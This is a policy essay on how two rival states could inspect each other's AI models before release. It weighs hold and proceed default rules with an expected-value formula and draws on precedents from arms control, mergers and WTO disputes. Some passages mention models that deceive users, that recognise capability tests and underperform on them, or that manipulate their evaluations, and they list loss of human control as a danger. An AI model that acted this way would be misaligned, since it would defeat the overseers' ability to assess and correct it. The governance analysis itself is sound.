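Another option is to station inspectors permanently at the site. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement lasted thirteen years. A resident team has no visa to wait for. It could also begin work before a model was finished, though A's developers would probably dislike that.

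### Can missiles be a guide to models?

Missile inspectors count objects that take years to build and change little from year to year, but AI models change every few months. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour learning from arms control but concede much of this. A chemical inspector checks whether a substance is present, while an AI inspector must judge whether a capability is dangerous. They also note that the chemical convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work, whereas inspectors would have to revise procedures for AI continually.

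Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that training the most advanced models requires enormous data centres and chips that very few companies can make, so inspectors have something physical to count. He thought international rules could concentrate on five to ten companies. But this is a better argument for inspecting training than for inspecting deployment, because inspectors can learn little from the number of chips about whether a particular model is safe to release. Belfield also says his proposals would be much less appealing if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power.

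The objection is strongest against copying the tests and the time limits. Six new models would arrive during a test ban inspection that ran for the full 130 days. The objection is weaker against copying the defaults, because who must act when time runs out does not depend on what the inspectors are examining. The test ban treaty partly separates the tests from the defaults. It fixes the votes and deadlines in its text and leaves much of the technical detail to manuals, which its staff can revise with the Executive Council's approval. A and B could do the same and update the tests every few months. They have no council, so both would have to agree to each update, and they would need to decide in advance whether the old tests would stay in use if they could not agree.

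## When is blocking worth its cost, and what lies between blocking and release?

Drug laws, merger rules and treaties all balance the harm from delay against the harm from a mistake, though seldom with numbers. For an AI model, a short formula can express this comparison. Suppose for now that B's inspectors are honest and work on A's model without interruption. At the end of each week they have either found a danger or found nothing, and the question is whether to delay the model's release another week.

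### The value of one more week

Another week prevents harm only if the model is dangerous, the inspectors discover this during the week, and keeping the model from the public then averts the damage. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *q* the chance that a week's work reveals a danger that is there, and *H* the harm that waiting would avert. On average, the week averts *p* × *q* × *H* of harm. Let *c* be the cost of a week's delay, including the developer's lost sales and whatever customers would have done with the model. Waiting is worthwhile if

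*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real model, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose *p* is 2%, *q* is 20%, *c* is 1 and *H* is 500, which makes the harm as bad as 500 weeks of delay. The first week's expected benefit is then 0.02 × 0.2 × 500 = 2.0, twice the harm of a week's delay.

If the inspectors find nothing in that week, the model is less likely to be dangerous than it was, because a dangerous one had a 20% chance of giving itself away. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

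new *p* = *p*(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *pq*) = 0.016 ÷ 0.996 ≈ 1.61%

The second week is therefore worth about 1.6, and the value keeps falling.

| Week | *p* at the start | Value of the week | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 2.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.61% | 1.61 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.29% | 1.29 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.03% | 1.03 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.83% | 0.83 | 1 |

The model should be held for four weeks, then released if it passes inspection. The rule is to release it once *p*, the chance that it is dangerous, drops below *c* ÷ (*qH*), which is 1% here. Four weeks of inspection would catch 59% of dangerous models, so a model that passes still has a 0.83% chance of being dangerous. That risk is acceptable under the rule because a fifth week of delay would do more harm than it prevented.

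Four weeks is also about the longest time outside evaluators have had. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that no leading developer appears to have given them more than 20 business days, the minimum under the EU's code of practice. That figure reflects what companies have been willing to give, not an estimate of *q*. Deeper access, such as letting evaluators retrain the model without filters, could raise *q* without lengthening the inspection.

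Looking one week ahead is enough only if every week's work is equally good. If the inspectors spend the first week setting up equipment, *q* is zero for that week, so that week fails the test on its own. But five weeks together would avert about 5.9 and cost 5, so in that case B should judge the whole plan rather than each week.

### If the model can be withdrawn

*H* includes only the harm that waiting would avert. Suppose A's company could withdraw the model after release and so avert 70% of the damage. Waiting would then avert only the other 30%, so *H* is 150, the first week is worth 0.6, and later weeks are worth less. No week of waiting is worthwhile, so the model should be released on day 0 while the inspectors continue their work. With these numbers, the first week of waiting is worthwhile only if withdrawal would avert less than half the harm.

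*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) reaches a similar result for a regulator that can learn a product's effects only by allowing it. The regulator should block the product beforehand only if it expects the product to do more harm than good and approval would be hard enough to undo later. If approval is easy to undo, even a product that looks harmful on balance may be worth allowing for a while, because the regulator can learn its actual effects and reverse the decision.

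Unlike that regulator, B's inspectors learn more while the model is held, so a short hold can be worthwhile even for a model that is probably beneficial. In the example, the expected harm is 2% of 500, or 10, which equals the value of ten weeks' use. If customers would use the model for a year, its benefits clearly exceed that harm, but a four-week hold is still worthwhile if nobody could withdraw the model after release.

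The 70% assumption is generous for some dangers. Withdrawal works well against gradual damage that somebody notices, like fraud or routine hacking. It does little if one customer gets instructions for a biological weapon on the second day. For published weights, the figure is close to zero.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren also warn that a firm may deliberately make its actions harder to undo. Their example is Facebook, which made a break-up harder when it began integrating its platform with WhatsApp's. An AI developer could do this by publishing the model's weights, or less visibly by building the model into hospitals and banks so that switching it off would cause damage. An agreement that relies on withdrawal should therefore forbid publishing the weights, and perhaps some critical uses, until the inspection is over.

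### Infinite harm and disputed odds

If *H* is infinite, as some people would say of human extinction, then *p* × *q* × *H* exceeds any finite cost whenever *p* and *q* are above zero. Clean weeks of inspection lower *p* but never to zero, so the model would never be released. The same reasoning would forbid almost anything, including waiting if delay had a tiny chance of causing an equal catastrophe.

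A very large but finite *H* is less of a problem, because each tenfold increase adds about ten weeks to the wait. The model would wait 14 weeks if *H* were 5,000 and 24 if it were 50,000. This assumes the inspectors still have useful tests to run in week 24. Once they run out, *q* is zero and further waiting averts no harm, however large *H* is.

Disagreement over *p* is harder to deal with. If A believes that *p* is 0.5%, the first week is worth 0.5 and the model should be released at once. If B believes that it is 10%, the model should wait 11 weeks. Both could be sincere, and there is no record of past catastrophes to settle the matter.

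*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to write rules when a key number is unknown, in this case the productivity of safety research. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than a year. A promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds for every level of productivity the regulator cannot rule out. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to halve the risk about 5.8 times, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, and the deadline leaves at most 30 months. The regulator can keep both promises only if research is at least 57% as productive as assumed.

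A and B could check their own agreement in the same way. Suppose they promise never to release a model with *p* above 1% and never to hold one for more than four weeks. If *p* starts at 2% and the inspectors find nothing, they can keep both promises only if *q* is at least about 16%. If they cannot be sure *q* is that high, they have to set a default rule by deciding in advance which promise they will break if they can't keep both.

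Gan's model also shows why *H* is easy to overstate. It separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger the current one already poses, and a pause in development removes only the first. A hold on deployment does even less, because the developer still has the finished model and can use it internally, and thieves could steal it. If half of the 500 could happen even with a hold, *H* is 250 and the first week exactly breaks even.

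### The case for a standing ban

Some researchers think no inspection could make the most advanced AI safe to release. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people at all mental work. Scher and colleagues argue that developers cannot read a model's goals from its weights or adjust them by hand, that current models already deceive users despite their makers' efforts, and that humanity could not recover from a failure at the highest level of capability. Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely.

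They think that *p* and *H* are very high and that *q* is close to zero. If so, an inspection is nearly pointless, but releasing the model is still not worth the risk. A ban needs a different test, which is whether *p* × *H* exceeds everything the model would ever be worth. With the invented figures, it would not if the model stayed useful for more than ten weeks, but with a 10% chance of extinction it easily could. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026), which uses a more conventional economic model, also finds that a regulator should have the power to ban a product without proof of harm when the expected harm is very large.

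The draft applies its halt to training because once a dangerous model exists, governments must also control its use. Training that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) would be illegal, which would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about three times that amount. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing before training began, so either side could veto it. The draft sets no deadline after which silence would count as approval, so training could be held indefinitely.

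The restrictions could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI and experts agree that the methods work. They concede that the agreement would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and give up the American lead. The weakest point is probably the condition for lifting the restrictions, since reasonable governments could disagree indefinitely about whether experts had reached a consensus. But a hold until B's inspectors are satisfied has the same weakness, and the draft at least explains what the wait is for.

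Customers would lose much less from a limited pause than from an open-ended one. In Gan's scenario, a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then repeats its original development path. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. These figures are only illustrative, because their inputs are the judgements of one forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

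### Approval before release, and its critics

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for approving each model rather than banning them. He compares advanced models to aircraft, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if their makers are careless. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, but only on those grounds.

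Amodei says that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so binding rules would probably have missed them. Anthropic supported disclosure laws instead, and began to support required approval once models had proved able to find serious software flaws. This amounts to claiming that both *p* and *q* have risen, because there is now a known danger and a way to test for it. The proposal's narrow scope is meant to keep *c* down. Anthropic would have to follow these rules itself, which makes the proposal somewhat more credible, although a large developer can also afford compliance more easily than a small one.

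Approval also puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes growing interest in safety cases, in which a developer sets out evidence that a model is safe enough to deploy. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) would require one before development starts, and Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually approve large training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches. The developer knows its model best, so a good safety case would help inspectors find faults sooner. B would still have to check it, since B has no reason to trust the claims of a company in A.

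In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues against licensing. He says models are closer to software or speech than to drugs, and that American law mostly punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission. Reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while developers release new models within months. Once a company needs permission, officials can use that requirement as leverage in unrelated disputes. Foreign developers would keep publishing weights that anyone can download, so a country that required licensing would bear the burden and gain little safety. Castro would rather repair insecure software, which criminals already exploit without advanced AI, and give CAISI more money to test models in partnership with their developers.

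Some of this argument is weaker when applied to an agreement between states. If A and B both accept inspections, neither bears the burden alone, though the agreement wouldn't cover developers in other countries. The point about leverage is much stronger, because the officials who grant permission would work for a rival state. Repairing software is sensible under any default because it lowers *H*, but it doesn't protect against biological weapons.

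Figueroa and colleagues give critics of licensing another argument. The regulator in their model cares more about consumers than about firms' profits, so it investigates too much and bans too readily. Nearly all of the cost *c* falls on A, so B's inspectors would give it even less weight and could hold a model too long even if they were honest.

Release by default also creates bad incentives. In the same model, if a regulator allows any product whose harm is unknown, discovering a harm brings a firm nothing but a fine, so the firm has no reason to look. Castro relies on developers' willingness to cooperate with testing. They have been fairly willing so far, but a company that expects bad results would have good reason to stop cooperating.

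### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model to a small group first, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos. This lowers *c*, because some customers already benefit, and it puts only part of *H* at risk. Suppose the small group brings 40% of the model's value and exposes the public to 10% of the harm. Holding back the full release then loses 0.6 a week and protects against a harm of 450. The first week is worth 1.8, three times the value lost, and the full release should wait five weeks instead of four, though the longer hold loses less value overall. Over the five weeks, the early users gain 2.0, at an expected harm of at most 1.0.

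Economic theory somewhat supports this design. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting, which delays benefits, from learning by doing, which risks irreversibly spreading a dangerous technology. They study a regulator that doesn't know what a firm has privately learned or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the technology may spread in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in, while leaving the firm free to go more slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* likewise finds that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up later.

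A and B could write the cap as a number of users that rises after each clean week. But Koh and Sanguanmoo model one regulator and one firm, whereas A and B would have to agree on each increase. Inspectors may also learn little from staging. Trusted partners are chosen because they are unlikely to misuse the AI model, so a month without incidents among 20 of them is weak evidence about what criminals would do. And if the cap is loose, the developer can call almost any release a trial, as Merrell did with thalidomide.

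### Hosted models and published weights

A rule could let a company sell access through its own servers immediately but forbid it to publish the weights until the inspection is finished. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises earlier research that ranks releases from fully closed, through staged and hosted access, to downloadable weights and full openness. A company can still withdraw a hosted model, which lowers *H*. In the example, a hosted model with an *H* of 150 should be released on day 0, while the same model with published weights should wait four weeks.

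Of the rules between blocking and release, this one follows most directly from the formula, and B could see from outside whether the company had obeyed it. It fails if someone steals the weights from the servers or if the damage happens before anyone notices. It would also delay ordinary releases by Chinese developers that publish their weights, while most leading American companies could sell access from the first day, so China might reasonably ask for something in return.

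### Thresholds and partial inspections

Negotiators could also use a quick test to set the default. Models that score below an agreed capability level would fall under a proceed rule, and the rest under a hold. This leaves the average *p* unchanged but separates models with a low *p* from those with a high one. Suppose the test flags one model in ten, and flagged models have a 15% chance of being dangerous. If the average is still 2%, the chance for each of the other nine is about 0.6%. Those nine should proceed at once, and the flagged model should wait 13 weeks. Without the test, all ten would wait four weeks each, for a total of 40 weeks.

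Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes something similar for development. The two governments would agree beforehand on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research or models trying to manipulate their tests, and specified work would slow or pause when those signs appeared. Agreeing on such a list is easier before anyone knows whose model will trigger it first.

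Most existing laws use training computation as the threshold because it is easy to measure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules, reports that the EU sets a lower threshold than US state bills and can also designate smaller models directly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, so a fixed threshold soon misses dangerous models. They would prefer to limit capabilities but say nobody can predict these before training. Under an agreement on deployment, inspectors can test the model because it already exists, but everything then depends on the quick test. A developer can train a model to score just under the line, and a model that recognises the test may perform below its ability.

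Inspectors could save time by examining only what has changed since the developer's last model. If half of the earlier results still apply, they can do two weeks' work in one, which raises *q* from 20% to 36%. The model should then wait three weeks instead of four, and the inspectors would catch 74% of dangerous models instead of 59%. Aviation has a partial precedent, since American regulators approve an aircraft's design once and then allow the manufacturer to build duplicates, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* explains.

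However, a new AI model is rarely a duplicate of an earlier one, and the old results may no longer hold after even slight retraining. Inspectors would also depend on the developer's account of what it had changed. Ten small updates, each too minor to justify a full inspection, could add up to a very different model. A and B could reduce these risks by repeating a random sample of the old tests after each update and requiring a full inspection after a set number of updates.

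### Provisional permission

Finally, the model could be released on day 30 on condition that the developer withdraws it if the inspectors later find a danger. This reduces *c* to almost nothing, because customers have the model while the inspection continues. It also lowers *H*, but only to the extent that the developer would actually withdraw the model and that withdrawing it would help.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model a product that is tested before release and studied further afterwards. Without regulation, the firm in their model releases the product at once and never withdraws it, because it earns the same profit whether or not the product harms others. The regulator therefore has to set the point at which bad news forces a withdrawal. A and B could do this by agreeing before release on a list of findings that would trigger withdrawal,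 such as evidence that the model helps a tester past a specified step in making a pathogen.

American law barely supports such a duty. CSIS reports that a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement. Accelerated drug approval shows that withdrawal can be slow even when one regulator has clear authority. Here, A's government would have to act against its own developer on a rival state's findings.

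Suppose withdrawal would avert 70% of the harm, but A would order it only six times out of ten. The option to withdraw then averts 42% on average. In the formula, *H* rises from 150 to 290 and the first week of waiting is worth 1.16, so the model should wait a week instead of being released on day 0.

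## Can a rival stall on purpose, and can a rule prevent it?

The formula for the value of waiting another week applies only if B's inspectors are honest and work without interruption. Otherwise, a hold rule rewards inspectors for stalling, and a proceed rule rewards hosts for obstructing them. The table shows the effects of one wasted week when a company in A has a model to sell.

| | Hold rule | Proceed rule |
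|---|---|---|
| B's inspectors waste a week | A's company loses a week of sales, and B's developers may win some of its customers | B loses a week of its own inspection time |
| A withholds access for a week | A's company loses a week of sales | B loses a week of inspection time, and A's company still deploys on schedule |

B's gain in sales is probably smaller than A's loss, because many customers would wait for A's model. B may also want the week's delay for other reasons, such as narrowing A's lead. But A can stall B's next model in return, and a state known for stalling may find it harder to get agreements on anything else. These risks deter B only if A can tell stalling from slow work.

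### What a veto is worth

Economists call it hold-up when one party waits until another has spent money it cannot get back, then demands better terms. By day 0, A's company has already paid for training and can recover the cost only by selling access. If B controls when the inspection ends, it can ask for something unrelated to the model, such as an end to A's export controls on chips.

Suppose again that each week of delay does A 1 unit of harm, and that B wants a concession that would do A 6 units of harm. A does better to give in if it expects B to drag the inspection out for ten weeks, but to wait if the agreement limits any hold to four weeks. Even with that limit, A does better to give in to a demand that would do it only 3 units of harm, and B can make a new demand with every model. With a new model every three weeks, B would have 17 opportunities a year.

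Anthropic's promises about future models, which helped to end the June 2026 hold, were a mild example of such a concession.

### Setting the default against whoever knows more

In 1989 the American legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner proposed the "penalty default" for contracts that leave something out. Courts usually fill such a gap with the term that most parties would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that the better-informed party dislikes, because that party will then reveal what it knows to avoid it.

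The standard example is an English case from 1854, in which a carrier delivered a broken mill shaft late and the mill stood idle. The case established that a carrier does not owe compensation for unusual losses it could not have foreseen. A miller with a lot to lose therefore has to tell the carrier so beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

A's developer knows its model best, so a hold rule works as a penalty default against A, keeping the model waiting until the developer has shown the inspectors enough. But B knows best why its own inspection is slow, and a hold rule puts no pressure on B to explain. A proceed rule puts pressure on B but removes it from A. No single default penalises both sides, which is the main argument for a clock that counts each lost day against the side that caused it.

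Later writers on contract law found a weakness in the idea. A party may keep quiet despite the penalty if revealing the truth would hurt it more. Similarly, a developer that expects its model to fail an inspection may choose a long dispute about access over a quick and honest answer.

### Obstruction in Iraq

Iraq behaved in much this way in the 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles, and made the end of an oil embargo depend on its disarmament. This was effectively a hold rule, since every month of obstruction prolonged the embargo, but Iraq still obstructed the inspections.

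According to the United Nations chronology of the inspections, Iraq kept inspectors out of its agriculture ministry from 6 to 29 July 1992, when they had reliable information that it held weapons archives. When they got in, the evidence was consistent with someone having removed things in the meantime. The chronology also records that Iraq delayed access to five sites by up to 17 hours in March 1996. According to the Washington Institute, inspectors who entered one site a day late reported that all the important documents had gone.

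In June 1996 the head of the UN commission, Rolf Ekéus, agreed on special procedures for sites that Iraq called sensitive, to respect its legitimate security concerns. He later told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that these procedures "implied some delay of access". In September 1997, inspectors waiting to enter a sensitive site filmed people moving files, burning documents and tipping ash into a river. That autumn Iraq also closed what it called "presidential sites" to inspectors. The UN did not finish its first visits to all eight until April 1998, after the Secretary-General had travelled to Baghdad to negotiate.

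Iraq also objected to the inspectors themselves. In November 1997 it ordered the Americans among them to leave, and the UN withdrew most of the team for about a week. In January 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with another team, saying that too many of its members were American or British. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that Iraq ended its cooperation that October, and that the commission's inspectors never returned after American and British air strikes in December.

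The chronology is the inspectors' account, and Iraq was a defeated country under threat of force, which A would not be. But A's developer would have a better claim to special procedures than Iraq had, because its weights and training methods really are valuable secrets. An AI agreement would probably need a similar rule for sensitive material, and that rule would give the host a respectable reason for delay. Extending the time limit by the hours lost would not recover a training log deleted during the delay.

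### Three chip mergers and a silent regulator

Stalling by an inspector is harder to document because from outside it looks like careful work. The closest cases come from China's merger authority, which can review mergers between foreign companies that do enough business in China. Three large American deals waited for its approval during disputes between Washington and Beijing.

Qualcomm, which makes chips for phones, agreed in October 2016 to buy the Dutch chipmaker NXP in a deal worth about $44 billion. By January 2018 it had eight of the nine approvals it needed, all but China's, according to Semiconductor Today (2018). In April the Chinese commerce ministry asked the companies to withdraw their filing and submit it again. They did so, and moved the end date of their contract from 25 April to 25 July (Qualcomm, 2018). When that date passed without China's approval, Qualcomm gave up the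 purchase and paid NXP a $2 billion termination fee.

Zeman (2018) noted in *Qualcomm Ends Bid to Acquire NXP, Ships 220M Chips* that China had not explained its position. In *Merger Control in China Following the Termination of Qualcomm/NXP*, the law firm McDermott considered whether trade tensions were responsible. It concluded that most mergers faced little extra risk in China, but that very large American ones might, particularly in sensitive industries or where there were legitimate competition concerns. Qualcomm's purchase was large and in a sensitive industry, so the regulator might have taken a long time over it without any political instruction.

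Intel's attempt to buy Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli chipmaker, for $5.4 billion ended in much the same way. The companies signed in February 2022 and abandoned the deal on 16 August 2023, the day after the contract deadline. Intel (2023) said only that it could not get the necessary approvals "in a timely manner", and paid Tower $353 million. Tower said it had received "no indications" about a required approval, according to Fox Business' *Intel drops multibillion-dollar deal to buy Israeli chipmaker Tower Semiconductor*. The Associated Press report in Fortune's *Intel is backing off a $5.4 billion deal* (2023) said the missing approval was China's and mentioned rising tensions with the United States. Those tensions suggest that China may have stalled on purpose, but they are weak evidence because they affected most dealings between the two countries in 2023.

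In the third case, the events came closer together. Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips, agreed in January 2024 to buy Ansys, an engineering software company, for $35 billion. Every other authority had cleared the deal, and people close to it expected China's decision by the end of June 2025. On 29 May the US Commerce Department restricted Synopsys's exports to China. Two weeks later the *Financial Times* reported that China had postponed its approval. One of the newspaper's sources blamed the restrictions, according to a summary in Design & Reuse's *Chinese regulator holds off on clearing $35B Synopsys-Ansys merger* (2025). The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on 2 July (Synopsys, 2025), and China approved the merger on 14 July.

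Even this delay has a fairly good innocent explanation. China's conditions for approving the merger look like ordinary competition policy. MLex's *Synopsys-Ansys merger approved by China's SAMR with conditions* (2025) reports that each company had to sell a line of software, and that for ten years they must honour existing contracts and not force customers to buy their products together. Synopsys could hardly promise to serve Chinese customers while its own government forbade it to supply them, so the export ban may have held up the review for a practical reason. The approval also came only two weeks later than expected. According to Caixin Global (2025), the United States had indicated that it would lift some restrictions after talks in London, at which China promised to review its own technology exports, so the merger was at most part of a larger bargain.

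Politics very likely affected the timing of the Synopsys approval and may well have caused the Qualcomm deal to fail. For Intel and Tower, the public evidence is little more than China's silence and its poor relations with the United States that year. All of these cases made the news, so we can't tell from them how often China delays American mergers for political reasons.

But China could stop both of the deals that failed without refusing them, because the companies had set a final date in their own contracts and the regulator only had to let it pass. An AI model has no such date, but it loses value with each newer model that appears, so B could do similar damage by delaying, without ever recording an objection. The refiling in April 2018 also shows how weak a time limit can be. A company that needs a regulator's goodwill will probably withdraw and refile when asked, which starts a new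 review.

### How a trade court judges delay

Governments that think another state is stalling can sometimes take it to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (1994) allows countries to keep out food, plants and animals that endanger health, but requires them to complete their checks "without undue delay".

The United States, Canada and Argentina used this rule against the European Union in 2003, complaining that it had stopped approving genetically modified crops. The EU denied that any moratorium existed. On 29 September 2006 a panel of judges found that a moratorium had been in effect from June 1999 to August 2003 and had led to undue delay, according to the WTO's news release (2006). Global Farmer Network, which welcomed the ruling, reports that the panel found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products it considered.

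The panel's test depends on the reason for a delay, not its length. In a later dispute over Argentine beef, another WTO panel set out the test in two steps. The complaining state must first show a delay, meaning time lost because the authority did nothing or could not proceed. It must then show that the delay was unjustifiable. Time lost through the applicant's own acts or failures does not count against the authority. An authority may also take the time it needs to be adequately confident that a product meets its rules, and may be justified in waiting longer if important new information arrives late.

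In the beef case, both sides had wasted time. Argentina asked the United States in November 2002 to let in fresh beef from its northern region, where there had been foot-and-mouth disease. Argentina took about a year to answer questions the Americans sent in October 2003, and the disease broke out again in 2003 and 2006. The Americans inspected the affected area in September 2006. The panel's chronology then has no entry until July 2010, when Argentina wrote to ask what was happening. In 2011 American officials told a WTO committee that they had completed their risk analysis. In the dispute, however, the United States argued that it had lacked the information to complete one until a further visit in November 2013.

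Argentina blamed the delay on politics, including a 2009 spending law that cut off money for approving Argentine meat, while the United States blamed Argentina's slow answers, its outbreaks and its record of concealing disease. The panel decided that the American failure to act was undue delay, as Mondaq reports. The United States admitted the beef from 1 September 2015, almost 13 years after the request, under a rule from its animal health agency, APHIS (2015).

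This is the most useful legal test for A and B because it separates the host's delay from the inspector's. It would excuse B for days when A withheld access, but not for days when B's own team did nothing. The beef panel also held that an authority must eventually decide, although it need not approve. Without that duty, B could keep an inspection open indefinitely and never give A a decision to challenge.

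The WTO procedure is far too slow to copy. Wüger (2006) explains in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* that a panel is normally supposed to finish in six months, but the one on modified crops took three years from its establishment. The complainants won, yet in 2016 the EU's ombudsman found unjustified delays in 20 applications for modified food and feed and called the problem systemic, according to FeedNavigator's *EU Ombudsman reprimands Commission over GM food and feed approval delays* (2016). *Prior Approval Systems and the Substance*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that the EU had really imposed a ban, which the panel treated as a mere procedural delay. B could likewise disguise a refusal as a slow inspection, and if it lost the case, it would only have to reach a decision.

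### Who pays for 22 lost days?

Suppose A and B adopt a 30-day clock and a proceed rule. A withholds access for the first 12 days, and B's inspectors then do nothing for 10 days. The result depends on which of these 22 days count toward the 30.

| Lost days that stop the clock | Clock runs out | Days of actual inspection by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 30 | 8 |
| The host's 12 days | Day 42 | 20 |
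| The host's 12 and the inspector's 10 | Day 52 | 30 |

If the clock never stops, A's obstruction works very well, because B has only eight days to inspect the model. If it stops for delays by either side, B loses no inspection time by sitting idle and delays A by ten days. If it stops only for delays by the host, neither side gains from its own delay. The company may deploy on day 42, so A has delayed its own model by 12 days without reducing B's inspection time, and B has wasted 10 of its 30 days.

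The inspection still isn't finished, since B needed 35 days of work and has done 20. This clock removes the reward for wasting time, but 30 days is still too short for this inspection. The clock also depends on the proceed rule. Under a hold rule, B's team could idle past day 42 and the model would still be blocked.

### How each side could cheat

B can stall most easily by making its own delay count as A's. On day 13 it asks for a document that it doesn't need, and if A takes ten days to find it, the inspection deadline moves from day 42 to day 52. The US Justice Department's model merger agreement partly addresses this by preventing the department from restarting the deadlines when it is late to point out a gap in the documents. Agreeing on a list of required documents before the model is ready would also help. But an honest inspector sometimes learns on day 20 that it needs something new,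 and a strict list would block that request too.

A can cheat by providing access too limited to be useful. It could open the model to inspectors on day 1 but allow only 100 queries a day when a proper test needs 10,000. If that counts as access, the clock is never paused and runs out on day 30. The agreement would have to define access by what inspectors can do with it, for example by setting a minimum number of queries.

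A maximum hold, of perhaps 60 days, would limit both B's requests and what B could demand in return for finishing. But it is hard to decide whether the host's own delays should count towards the 60 days. If they do, A can withhold access until time runs out, but if they don't, B can extend the hold beyond 60 days by blaming A. Negotiators have to choose which abuse they would rather tolerate. They should also forbid B from requesting a new submission of the same model, or the companies may end up agreeing to start again, as Qualcomm and NXP did.

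A rule could also require B to give written reasons for any delay. That would at least prevent the silence that Tower described, and A could compare the reasons with B's later conduct. But a government can nearly always find a reason. The conditions on the Synopsys merger would look much the same whether China delayed it to protect competition or to gain leverage. B could say that its reason is secret, particularly if it concerns a weapons test.

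A neutral timekeeper could decide which side caused each delay without judging the model itself. The timekeeper would need fewer secrets than an inspector, because most of the evidence is a record of requests and replies. The problem is finding someone both states will accept. In the beef dispute, the United States objected to every expert on the first list because all had been closely involved in the international animal health body's assessment of Argentina. The panel took from 6 March to 23 May 2014 to choose four experts, and one then dropped out. With a 30-day clock, A and B would therefore have to appoint the timekeeper and a few substitutes before the first model was ready.

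A joint inspectorate, with staff from both states, would give A and B a shared record of what happened each day. B's staff would also find it harder to idle with A's staff in the room. But if both halves had to sign the final report, B's half could stall by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, A's half alone could clear A's models. The joint team would therefore still need a default rule for its own disagreements.

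Of the possible remedies, equal treatment penalizes stalling most directly. The WTO's food-safety agreement has a version of this rule, which requires governments to check imports no less favourably than similar domestic products. Under such a rule, B could hold A's models no longer than its own, and A could answer a delay with one of the same length. Suppose B gains 0.3 for each week it delays one of A's models and loses 1 for each week A delays one of B's. If both countries have the same number of models, B loses more than it gains by stalling. But if A's developers finish 17 models a year and B's finish 5, B gains 5.1 and loses 5.0 when every model is delayed by a week, so the threat of retaliation may not deter a country that has far fewer models to release.

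B could also delay a minor model of its own to justify delaying A's best one. If A retaliates against a delay that B made in good faith, B may retaliate too, and both countries' developers will wait longer with no gain in safety.

### When the cause of the delay is in dispute

The calculation that ends on day 42 assumes that everyone agrees about who wasted which days. A might say that it offered access on day 1, with a limit on queries to prevent B from copying the model's abilities, and that B chose to spend 12 days arguing. That would put the deadline at day 30. B might reply that the limit made testing impossible, and that its inspectors idled for the next 10 days only because they were waiting for A's logs. That would put the deadline at day 52. The difference is 22 days, about as long as A's developers need to finish another model.

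On day 30, the company wants to deploy and B objects that time remains. A has a reason to dispute every lost day if the company may deploy while the timekeeper decides, and B has the same reason if the company must wait. This situation also needs a default rule, though the rule matters much less if the timekeeper can decide in three days. For published weights, waiting three days is clearly safer.

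The timekeeper could split the disputed days equally, which here would give day 41. But a side that expects a split will exaggerate its claim, because it gains half of every day it adds. A rule could instead require the timekeeper to choose one side's figure in full, as arbitrators do in American baseball salary disputes. An exaggerated claim is then likely to lose. If A claims day 30 and the timekeeper thinks the fair answer is about day 42, B can win by claiming day 45, which is closer.

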